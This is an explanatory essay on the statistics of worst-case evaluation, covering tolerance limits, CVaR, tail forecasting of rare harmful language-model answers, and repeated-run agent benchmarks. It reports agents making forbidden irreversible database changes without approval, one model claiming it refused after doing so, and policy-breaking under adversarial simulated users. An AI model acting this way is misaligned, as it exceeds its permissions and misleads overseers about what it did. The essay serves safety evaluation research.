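Counting passes and failures ignores how close each run came to the bar. If the bar were 60 newtons, all ten squeezes would pass, and the engineer could claim with 95% confidence that at least 74% of squeezes would. Her claim would be no stronger if the bar were 6,000 newtons. A run far below the bar is better evidence than one just under it only if something connects the runs that were made to the ones that weren't.

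A small number of runs can support a stronger claim if the results are assumed to follow a normal distribution. A limit of 60 newtons is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean of the ten squeezes, which under that assumption supports a claim that at least 99% of squeezes stay within it. The claim depends on failures being extreme cases of ordinary variation, so that an arm that could reach 60 newtons would reach 40 or 50 more often. If a recipe's cost instead jumps from 0.03 to 0.5, a comfortable margin in the successful runs gives no warning of the failures.

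Knowing how the system works can make it possible to draw a stronger conclusion about the maximum from a few runs. Suppose the squeeze force depends only on the arm's starting position, which varies over 20 centimeters, and the engineer can show from the mechanics that moving the start by one centimeter changes the force by at most 2 newtons. She divides the 20 centimeters into ten equal intervals and runs one trial from the middle of each, so every possible starting position is within one centimeter of a tested one. If the hardest of these squeezes is 41 newtons, no squeeze can exceed 43.

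This is a strict worst-case claim from ten runs, with no proportion or confidence level, and it depends on the mechanical argument being correct. If the force also depended on temperature, or jumped at some position between two trials, the bound could be false. The method also needs inputs that can be arranged so that neighboring ones give similar results. Seeds can't be arranged this way, because the result of training with seed 41 gives no indication of the result with seed 42.

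## How bad the unseen runs can be

A 95/95 claim leaves up to one run in twenty uncovered and puts no limit on the cost of those runs. Suppose three robot arms each squeeze with 10 to 30 newtons in 95% of trials and differ only in the other 5%:

| Arm | The other 5% of squeezes | 0.95-quantile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all between 30 and 35 newtons | 30 | 32.5 |
| B | 4% between 30 and 35 newtons, 1% at 400 | 30 | 106 |
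| C | all at 400 newtons | 30 | 400 |

A quantile limits how often the force exceeds a given value, but not by how much. All three arms keep 95% of squeezes at or below 30 newtons. But if a glass cracks above 36 newtons, arm A never breaks one, arm B breaks one in a hundred and arm C breaks one in twenty.

The maximum has the opposite weakness. It shows how bad the worst run was but gives little indication of how common such runs are. In 59 trials of arm B, there is a 55% chance of seeing no 400-newton squeeze, in which case the results look much like arm A's. If exactly one occurs, the maximum is 400 newtons, but one such run in 59 is compatible with a true rate from 0.04% to 9.1% (the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval at 95% confidence). The engineer can't tell from that maximum whether she has arm B or arm C.

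### Averaging the worst runs

The last column of the table is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) for p = 0.95, which combines frequency and severity in one number. Vincent and colleagues define it as an average over quantiles:

CVaR = 1/(1 − p) · ∫ q(γ) dγ, taken from γ = p to γ = 1,

where q(γ) is the γ-quantile of the cost. With p = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and for any p it is at least as high as both the mean and the p-quantile. *SHARP* (2026), a method for comparing the social harms of language models, uses the 0.95-CVaR over prompts as its main safety measure, because it captures how severe the tail is and not merely where the tail begins.

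*SHARP* and Chan et al. use a shorter definition, the average of all results at or beyond the quantile. It agrees with the integral when results are continuously distributed, but the two can differ when results are tied. If the arm that drops the glass in 3% of trials scores 1 for a drop and 0 otherwise, its 0.95-quantile is 0. Every trial is at or above 0, so the shorter definition averages them all and gives the mean, 0.03. The integral gives 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, because drops make up 60% of the worst 5% of trials.

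In this example CVaR is the failure probability divided by 1 − p, so it gives no information beyond the failure probability. More generally, *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that CVaR moves exactly with the mean if results below the best possible one are rarer than the tail share. CVaR is most useful when failures differ in size.

### A bound on CVaR needs a ceiling on costs

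The average of the worst 5% of observed runs only estimates CVaR. In 100 trials of arm B, there is a 37% chance that no 400-newton squeeze occurs, and the estimate is then about 33 newtons, while the true CVaR is 106.

Vincent and colleagues give an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ, provided the analyst knows a cost U that no run can exceed. It uses the margin ε from the DKW inequality, because a slice of probability as large as ε might be missing from the observed tail. The bound assumes the worst, puts the whole slice at U, and fills the rest of the worst 1 − p share with the highest observed costs:

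[ ε U + (k/n − ε − p) X(k) + (X(k+1) + … + X(n))/n ] / (1 − p),

where k is the smallest rank for which k/n is at least p + ε. If ε is larger than 1 − p, the missing slice fills the entire tail, and the bound is simply U. For a 95/95 claim, the data start to matter only at 600 runs, compared with 59 for the quantile. For 99% proportion and 95% confidence, the numbers are 14,979 and 299.

Even beyond the minimum, U dominates the bound for a long time. For arm A, whose true CVaR is 32.5 newtons, typical values are as follows:

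| Runs | Weight on U | Bound if U = 50 newtons | Bound if U = 500 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 99.9% | 50.0 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 77% | 46.5 | 395 |
| 10,000 | 24% | 37.2 | 147 |
| 100,000 | 8% | 34.0 | 69 |

Much of this difficulty comes from the DKW inequality, not from CVaR itself. After 299 runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of squeezes exceed the observed maximum. She can therefore assign U to one fifth of the worst 5% of squeezes and the observed maximum to the other four fifths, which gives the valid bound 0.2 U + 0.8 X(n). For arm A this is typically 37.7 newtons with U = 50 and 128 newtons with U = 500. These bounds are about as good as the DKW version gives with 10,000 runs. With a very large number of runs the DKW version is better, because it approaches the true CVaR and the simpler bound doesn't. The engineer has to choose between them before she sees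 the results.

Neither version works without U. Suppose arm A also has a fault that occurs once in 100,000 trials. A test of 1,000 trials misses it 99% of the time. If the fault causes a loss of c, it adds about c/5,000 to the 0.95-CVaR, so a large enough c will push the CVaR above any bound that the engineer calculated from fault-free results. A bound on the CVaR, like a bound on the mean, therefore requires knowledge about the tail from outside the test. Two common choices, according to Vincent and colleagues, are a ceiling like U and an assumption that the tail falls off at least as fast as a normal distribution's.

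When costs have no natural ceiling, they suggest clipping, which means counting any cost above a chosen limit as equal to that limit, and they do this in their own experiments. This gives a valid bound on the clipped cost, but it can hide the severity that CVaR is supposed to measure. If every squeeze above 50 newtons counts as 50, arm C's CVaR falls from 400 to 50. Clipping is harmless where more force does no more damage, as with a glass that has already broken at 36 newtons. But a hand in the gripper would be hurt worse at 400 newtons than at 36.

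### CVaR across training runs and trials

Chan and colleagues (2019) apply CVaR to final performance across all training runs and to repeated trials of one trained policy. Because an algorithm that learns on a real machine can do damage before training ends, they also apply it within a single training run, to drops in performance from one checkpoint to the next and to falls from the best performance so far.

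"Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" compared five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four on 60 Atari games, and found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. Its rankings have bootstrap intervals, but they only compare algorithms and don't bound how bad future runs can be. With 20 training runs or fewer, the worst 5% is a single run, so the estimate of CVaR, the average over that worst 5%, is just the maximum.

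Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, applied the same measure to agents that defend simulated computer networks. They trained agents 25 times under each of several reward schemes and tested each trained policy for 1,000 episodes. The cost was the number of computers the attacker controlled, averaged over time. In a 13-computer network, the three best schemes scored as follows:

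| Reward during training | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A point for each step in which the attacker is contained | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| The same, with a penalty if the key server is hit | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| The simulator's standard, detailed rewards | 1.41 | 2.02 |

Of the three schemes, the one with the best average has the worst tail. The detailed rewards look safer in this network, although Bates and colleagues conclude that simpler rewards produce lower-risk policies. Their conclusion holds in their other simulator, where the best simple scheme had a tail cost of 2.16 and the detailed schemes were above 6.5.

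These estimates also have no margin of error. With 1,000 episodes of one policy and a ceiling of 13 computers, the DKW bound on the 0.95-CVaR would be above 10, which is too loose to be useful. The bound built on the maximum would put only 6% of the weight on the ceiling. More runs would help, but each run of a language-model workflow takes several calls to the model. *Tail-Influence Sampling* is therefore designed to use a limited budget on the steps whose uncertainty most affects the CVaR estimate, instead of on complete runs.

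### The worst of a million uses

CVaR at 95% averages the worst 5% of runs. If a system runs a million times, its owner may care more about the single worst run. The relevant quantile is near 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of runs. On average, one run in m exceeds this quantile, and the chance that at least one of the m runs does is about 63%.

To be 95% confident that no more than one use in m will be worse than the worst test run, a developer would need about 3m test runs, or three million when m is a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compare typical test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed language models handle each day. No order statistic from such a small test set can estimate the worst of billions of uses, so a developer who wants that figure has to extrapolate.

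Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many results. Suppose the engineer makes 1,000 squeezes and keeps the ten hardest. On average, a share i/(n + 1) of all possible runs lies above the i-th highest of n values, so she assigns the hardest squeeze a share of 1/1,001, the second-hardest 2/1,001, and so on. She plots the logarithm of each share against the force and fits a straight line. If the line passes through 30 newtons at a share of 1 in 100 and 36 newtons at 1 in 1,000, each tenfold drop in the share adds 6 newtons. Extending the line gives 42 newtons at 1 in 10,000 and 54 newtons at 1 in a million.

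The justification is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large number of independent runs, suitably rescaled, approaches one of only three shapes, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. The straight line belongs to the Gumbel shape. The other two shapes can pass through the same observed values and then diverge:

| Shape | Each tenfold drop in the share | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
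|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull (costs have a ceiling) | adds half as much as the one before | 36 | 39 | 41 |
| Gumbel (straight line) | adds 6 newtons | 36 | 42 | 54 |
| Fréchet (power law) | multiplies the force by 1.2 | 36 | 43 | 62 |

Ten values can't reliably distinguish these shapes. Even if the engineer knows that the line is straight, the slope estimated from ten values has a standard error of about a third of its value, so the forecast rise from 36 to 54 newtons is uncertain by about 6 newtons either way. Unlike the binomial rule's guarantee, this forecast depends on a model of the tail.

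### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, apply the straight-line method to language models. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior, because a single answer only shows whether the model misbehaved that time. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and this number is informative even if no test answer was harmful.

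They transform each probability P into a score, −log(−log P), and fit a line to the ten highest scores. On this line, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁵ among 1,000, each tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by 5/6. Three more increases bring the total to a million queries, where the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁹, or one in 800.

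In the main experiment, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, all designed to draw out a particular piece of information. Jones and colleagues measured how likely four versions of Claude were to give a specific harmful answer. They then took test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

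| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line is clearly better than the log-normal fit, whose shape depends mostly on ordinary queries. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. With larger test sets of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

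For a safety claim, the direction of the error matters more than its size. The line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased, which is right for an estimate. But a 95% confidence bound may be too low in at most 5% of cases, so the forecast would need a substantial margin before it could support a safety claim at that confidence level. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

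Errors were smaller in two other experiments. In one, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. In the other, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, or 0.19 where no test result had exceeded one half. The errors were smaller partly because a probability already near one half can't rise by even one order of magnitude.

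The third row of the table shows a separate danger, which developers will miss if they watch only for the worst query. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one, even though no single query looks risky.

Jones and colleagues are optimistic in suggesting that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and their experiments cover at most about three. The forecast error caused by any error in the slope also grows in proportion to the logarithmic distance.

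### Measuring rare answers

The method depends on knowing small elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when judged only on their most likely answer to each request, which was harmful for 1.6% of requests. Over 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%.

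Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful and the original would have produced each of those 5,000 times less often, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 of these samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

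The weighting is correct on average, but it needs access to the model's internals, and the altered model has to produce the same kinds of harm as the original. If the altered model rarely produces one kind, a small sample will probably miss it.

They then tried to predict the risk of new queries. They used 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, 7,725 in all, and split them at random into 30% for testing and 70% to stand for later use. From the test part they took F(τ), the share of queries with an elicitation probability at or below a threshold τ. The chance that at least one of m later queries exceeds τ is then

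1 − F(τ)ᵐ.

Angell and colleagues call the predictions reliable and show them in a plot, but they don't give a number for the error. Their test was much easier than Jones and colleagues' test. The later set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and if they split the data by individual rewording, as their description suggests, nearly every request appeared in both sets. They also state that they don't rely on extreme value limits, and their formula doesn't extrapolate in the sense used above. For any τ above the highest value in the test set, F(τ) is 1, so the predicted risk is zero.

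Their rewordings show how much a query's risk can change. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. Among the 25 rewordings that asked for essentially the same thing, the highest estimate was 1.5 in a thousand.

### Failures that testing never touched

Suppose the engineer's arm has a software fault that makes it squeeze with 400 newtons once in 100,000 trials. Her 1,000 squeezes have a 99% chance of missing it, and if they do, the straight line still gives 54 newtons for the worst of a million uses. But the fault will occur about ten times in those million uses. The ten hardest ordinary squeezes carry no information about the fault because they have a different cause.

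Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of the straight-line forecast into three parts. The first is noise from the random test set, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second comes from curvature in the tail and can make the forecast too high or too low, as in the table of three shapes. The third arises when later use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, and it makes the forecast too low.

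In practice, their forecasts erred in the dangerous direction. On real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 test cases for that model were worse. Jones and colleagues had seen underestimates in only a third of cases. One likely reason for the difference is that each of Jones and colleagues' query sets came from a single model following a single instruction, whereas real users' prompts are a mixture of many kinds.

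Since no forecaster can predict a failure from unrelated data, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They fine-tune it so that its highest test scores better predict its worst later ones, allowing only changes that lower its risk scores. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training repeatedly compares small samples with much larger ones, so it can correct only for rare inputs that appear in the training data.

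Another approach is to search for severe cases while tracking how improbable they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this in stages. They draw a set of random prompts and keep those with the most severe responses. They then make small random changes to these prompts, accept only changes that keep the response at least as severe as the current threshold, raise the threshold, and repeat. If three stages each keep the worst tenth and 30% of the final set exceeds the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. They applied this to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations.

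In a staged search, evaluators observe severe failures directly instead of extrapolating to them, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that provoking many severe failures can be dangerous, even in a test. The search can also miss a failure that can't be reached through small, increasingly severe steps, such as the arm's software fault. The probabilities apply only to the prompts that Eshra and colleagues generate, which are strings of randomly selected word fragments. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use, and the probabilities changed substantially when they generated the prompts from a different model's vocabulary.

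## How evaluations of AI models and agents report repeated runs

People who test AI agents seldom report a quantile or a tolerance limit. They usually run each task several times, mark each run as a success or a failure, and report one of four measures of the best or worst run in a set.

| Measure | What it reports | In terms of cost |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds | the lowest cost meets the bar |
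| pass^k | the chance that all k attempts succeed | the maximum meets the bar |
| Fail@k | the chance that at least one of k attempts fails | the maximum exceeds the bar |
| Minimum over seeds | the lowest score in n runs | the maximum cost, X(n) |

The k in these names is the number of attempts, not a rank, so the formulas below use m for it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, which tests agents that serve a simulated customer. If success means behaving safely, Fail@k is one minus pass^k.

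### The score changes with the number of attempts

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of doing something unsafe each time it carries out a certain task. Its scores are then as follows:

| Attempts, m | All safe (pass^k) | At least one unsafe (Fail@k) | At least one safe (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 22.6% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 40.1% | over 99.9% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 95.2% | over 99.9% |

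Every row describes the same agent, so these scores mean little unless the report also gives m. The pass^k in the last row is also this agent's chance of passing the 59-run test for a 95/95 claim.

For a single task, pass^k is the proportion of safe runs raised to the power k. "pass^5 is at least 77.4%" and "at least 95% of runs are safe" are therefore the same claim and need the same number of runs to support them. A larger k makes rare failures look more serious, but it adds no evidence unless the evaluator also makes more runs.

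An evaluator who has made more than m runs can use all of them. If f of n runs failed, the share of all possible groups of m runs that contain no failure is

C(n − f, m) / C(n, m),

and the share that contain at least one success is 1 − C(f, m) / C(n, m). Bjarnason and colleagues calculate pass^k and pass@k this way for each task and then average over tasks. With three failures in ten runs, 21 of the 252 groups of five are free of failures, so pass^5 is 8.3%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.7 to the fifth power gives 16.8% instead. That shortcut is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises a fifth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

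### Scores for a mix of tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent must fix, with automated tests to check the result. They ran three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns their output) and two settings for randomness. Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations gave 60,000 attempts. Two of the combinations scored as follows:

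| Agent | pass^5 | Single attempt | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If every task had been equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, a single-attempt score of 34.4% would have implied a pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) of 0.5% and a pass@5 (at least one succeeds) of 87.9%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. Converting an average success rate into a score for five attempts therefore requires results for each task.

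The paper describes pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Both are estimates rather than statistical bounds, because they include no margin for chance, and both keep changing as m grows.

Failures in safety tests cluster in a similar way. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in long conversations in which a simulated user tries to get the agent to break a policy, for example by claiming that a manager has already approved a request. The simulated user adapts to the agent's answers, so two runs of the same scenario can take different paths. In the paper's preliminary results, Fail@k rose from 3% for one run to 8% for five with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 23% to 42% with GPT-4o. If every scenario had carried the same risk of failure, the five-run figures would have been 14% and 73%.

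The lower figures apply to someone who repeats one scenario five times. With GPT-4o, the chance of at least one failure across five different scenarios, drawn at random from the same set, is 73%. Fail@5 on a benchmark therefore understates the risk across five different scenarios, and the gap grows as failures become more concentrated in a few scenarios.

An average over prompts can also hide how failures are distributed. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sampled 100 answers to each safety prompt, whereas standard benchmarks take three or fewer. About 5.5% of answers failed at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word, and 7.6% failed at temperature 1. The 5.5% figure could mean that 5.5% of prompts fail every time, in which case one sample per prompt would find them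 all. It could also mean that every prompt fails 5.5% of the time, in which case a given prompt would have an 84% chance of passing three samples in a row.

For a later comparison of four models, Broadwater planned 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, reasoning that failures appear sooner when answers vary more. The evidence about each prompt is therefore weakest at the highest temperature.

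### One run of a benchmark

Most papers report a single run of an agent on each task. Bjarnason and colleagues had ten complete scores for each of their 12 combinations, and the best and worst differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that standard deviation, an unchanged agent has about a 17% chance of scoring at least two points higher on a second run.

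By one calculation, detecting a real improvement of two points in the average score takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. Nine runs give little information about how often an agent fails on any particular task.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a model's output. In one example, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then differed slightly in phrasing. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

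### Damage that a single test misses

A wrong answer on a coding benchmark does little harm, but an agent with access to a company's database can do damage that is hard to undo. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) examined whether agents that do damage do it in every run. Khurdi gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems and made 2,128 runs, usually 8 or 16 per model per task. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task.

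In one task, the agent has to stop because an advisory board hasn't approved a change. At least one model from each of the six families went ahead anyway in some runs. The last column assumes that the observed share is the true failure probability:

| Model | Runs with damage | Share | Chance that five test runs are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 of 16 | 75% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 of 32 | 38% | 10% |
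| Mistral Small 24B | 4 of 16 | 25% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 16% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 16 | 6% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 6% | 72% |

No model did damage in every run of any task. Khurdi found that, for the 13 combinations of model and task that had produced damage in the development stage, a single run would be clean 80% of the time on average. For models kept aside to confirm the findings, the figure was 57.5%, but it comes from only five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight Khurdi had set beforehand.

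Both figures probably understate the problem. The calculation includes only combinations that produced damage during the runs, so it leaves out most of those that fail in 1% of runs, which are the ones a single test is most likely to miss.

Khurdi calculates that an auditor would need about 18 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%. This assumes that the true damage rate equals the observed 16%. The 95% interval for that rate is 5.3% to 32.8%, and at the lower end the auditor would need about 55 runs.

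The paper's evidence shows that one run per task cannot certify an agent that takes actions, but the paper concludes more broadly that testing before deployment cannot. Fifty-nine clean runs would support a 95/95 claim about one task under the tested conditions. If the claims for all 20 tasks must hold together with 95% confidence, each task needs 117 clean runs, or 2,340 per model. That is more than the study's total for all nine models, so the obstacle is the number of runs required.

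The title's claim also calls for caution. Five combinations produced damage in the confirmation stage, and none did so in every run, but Khurdi notes that this result is compatible with as many as 45% of such combinations producing damage every time. Khurdi also explains that the tasks were written to produce damage in only some runs.

### Safe once and safe every time

In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) found many tasks that models failed on every attempt. Their 110 tasks are ordinary office requests with a hidden risk. In one, a manager wants to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent must keep the subject off a calendar that the whole company can read. Four models each attempted every task five times. An attempt counted as safe if the agent did nothing harmful, even if it stopped to ask a question instead of finishing.

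| Model | Tasks safe in all five attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80 | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10 | 9.1% |

The order of the last two models depends on the measure. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe at least once on 51.8% of tasks, compared with 46.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Counting a task as safe after one safe attempt favors DeepSeek because it was less consistent, with mixed results on 47 tasks compared with 25 for Gemini.

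Gemini was unsafe in all five attempts on 59 of the 110 tasks, and DeepSeek on 53. Even a task with a 75% failure probability, the highest rate Khurdi observed, would produce five failures in a row only 24% of the time. Many of these tasks must therefore have higher failure rates than any in Khurdi's study. The likely reason is that Li and colleagues kept tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often failed, so many of them are hard for similar models too. Neither study shows how consistent failures are in everyday work, and the percentages in the table are not failure rates for ordinary office requests.

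Five safe attempts are also weak evidence about any one task, and with more attempts per task all four scores would probably fall.

Rankings can also depend on the statistic reported when costs are measured on a scale. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had eight models collect trade records from an unreliable simulated data service. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by how well its records matched the true ones. Each seed produced a different set of faults and duplicates. GPT-4o came fifth by average score, but its worst run scored 0.00, while Claude Haiku 4.5's worst scored 0.787. If cost is 1 minus the score, the maximum costs are 1.00 and 0.213. Like any maxima, they are comparable only if every model had the same number of seeds.

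### Which attempt is the cautious one

A cautious report gives the model's worst attempt when the claim is about safe behavior and its best attempt when the claim is about a dangerous capability, because someone who wants to misuse a model can often retry until they succeed. Both are the maximum if each run is scored by how strongly it counts against the safety claim. For example, if the claim is that a model cannot break into a network, a successful break-in counts against the claim, so the model's best attempt gets the highest score.

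Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. By the formulas above, its pass@5 is 91.7% and its pass^5 is zero. Reporting only pass^5 would make the model look harmless, although an attacker with five tries would probably get in. Reporting pass@5 for safe behavior could make an agent that leaked private data in most attempts look nearly perfect.

The appropriate statistic can depend on how the model will be used. If a failed break-in alerts the defenders and ends the attack, the chance of success on a single attempt is more relevant than pass@5, but the claim then depends on the defenders noticing. For useful work, pass@k is a fair measure when someone can recognize a good result and discard the others without harm, as a programmer with reliable tests can. It is not a fair measure when a failed attempt does damage that a later success doesn't undo, such as when an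 agent deletes a company's customer records.

The number of attempts should also match the threat. Five attempts may be enough to represent a person typing prompts by hand, but not an automated attacker who can make thousands. Estimating the risk from thousands of attempts requires either far more runs or a forecast of the tail of the distribution.

### What ten attempts can show

Long tasks are expensive, so evaluators may make only ten attempts. Suppose one model completes a simulated network attack of many steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completes it in 6 of 10. The success rate has apparently doubled, but the Clopper–Pearson intervals overlap widely:

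| Completed attacks | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

If the two versions were equally capable and completed nine attacks between them, the newer one would complete six or more about 18% of the time, so the results are only weak evidence of an improvement.

The uncertainty remains large when an evaluator converts the first result, 3 successes in 10 attempts, into a score for several attempts. A true success rate of 7% gives a 29% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and a true rate of 65% gives a chance above 99%. The pass@5 calculated from this result is 91.7%, which falls within that range, and a report that gives only this figure hides how uncertain the estimate is after ten attempts.

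For a safety decision, the difference between the versions may matter less than the fact that either succeeded. Three successes refute a claim that the model can't complete the attack. An upper limit on its success rate is much harder to establish, because 3 successes in 10 runs leave an upper bound of 61% even at one-sided 95% confidence.

### Deciding whether a run failed

All these calculations assume f is known, but counting failures can be harder for an agent than for a robot gripper. In 12 of 16 runs of Khurdi's approval task, Llama-3.3-70B made the forbidden change and then said it had refused. Someone who read only the transcripts would have counted these runs as safe refusals. The test environment's own checks covered only the parts of the database that the task named, and they passed 18 of the 20 damaging runs by the models in the confirmation stage.

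BARC-Bench uses GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether each attempt was unsafe. On a sample of 300 attempts, its verdict matched the majority of three human reviewers 90% of the time. Small errors add up when all five attempts must be safe. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe attempts at random, an agent that never did anything unsafe would score 77%. Errors in the other direction would hide real violations. Extra runs don't correct either kind of error, and they narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

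A score can also reflect the test setup rather than the model. In the original version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues examined, the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. Two leading models each averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer gave invented records the same mark as correct ones because it relied on their format and the agent's own report. Under those conditions, the worst run would have revealed almost nothing about the model.

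Marking runs as passes or failures also discards how severe each failure was. Khurdi's program grades damage, but by the type of change, not the amount. One run reassigned 189 customer cases that the agent had no reason to touch and was still graded "low". In pass^k or Fail@k, that run counts the same as one that reassigned a single case.

### Zero results in developers' documents

Developers often support a safety claim by reporting that a model never succeeded at a dangerous task. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, audited such claims from eight developers, looking for the earliest suitable document from each between January 2025 and August 2026. Three of the selected claims gave a count and explained what it counted:

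| Document | Reported result | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini system card | 0 of 10 attempts at one AlphaFold task | 26% chance of success per attempt |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges solved, scored by pass@30 | 53% of similar challenges |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | 0 of 13 hacking challenges solved, with several attempts at each | 21% of similar challenges |

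The bounds come from the formula for n runs without a failure, not from the audit. The last two are only a rough guide because they also assume that the challenges are a random sample of similar ones, which is unlikely for a hand-picked set.

The three zeros are not comparable. OpenAI counts attempts at a single task, so its result doesn't cover other tasks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind count whole challenges and treat a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is the cautious rule for a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind made between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge, depending on its complexity. The 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is 45% after five failures and 9.5% after 30, but either result counts as one unsolved challenge in the total.

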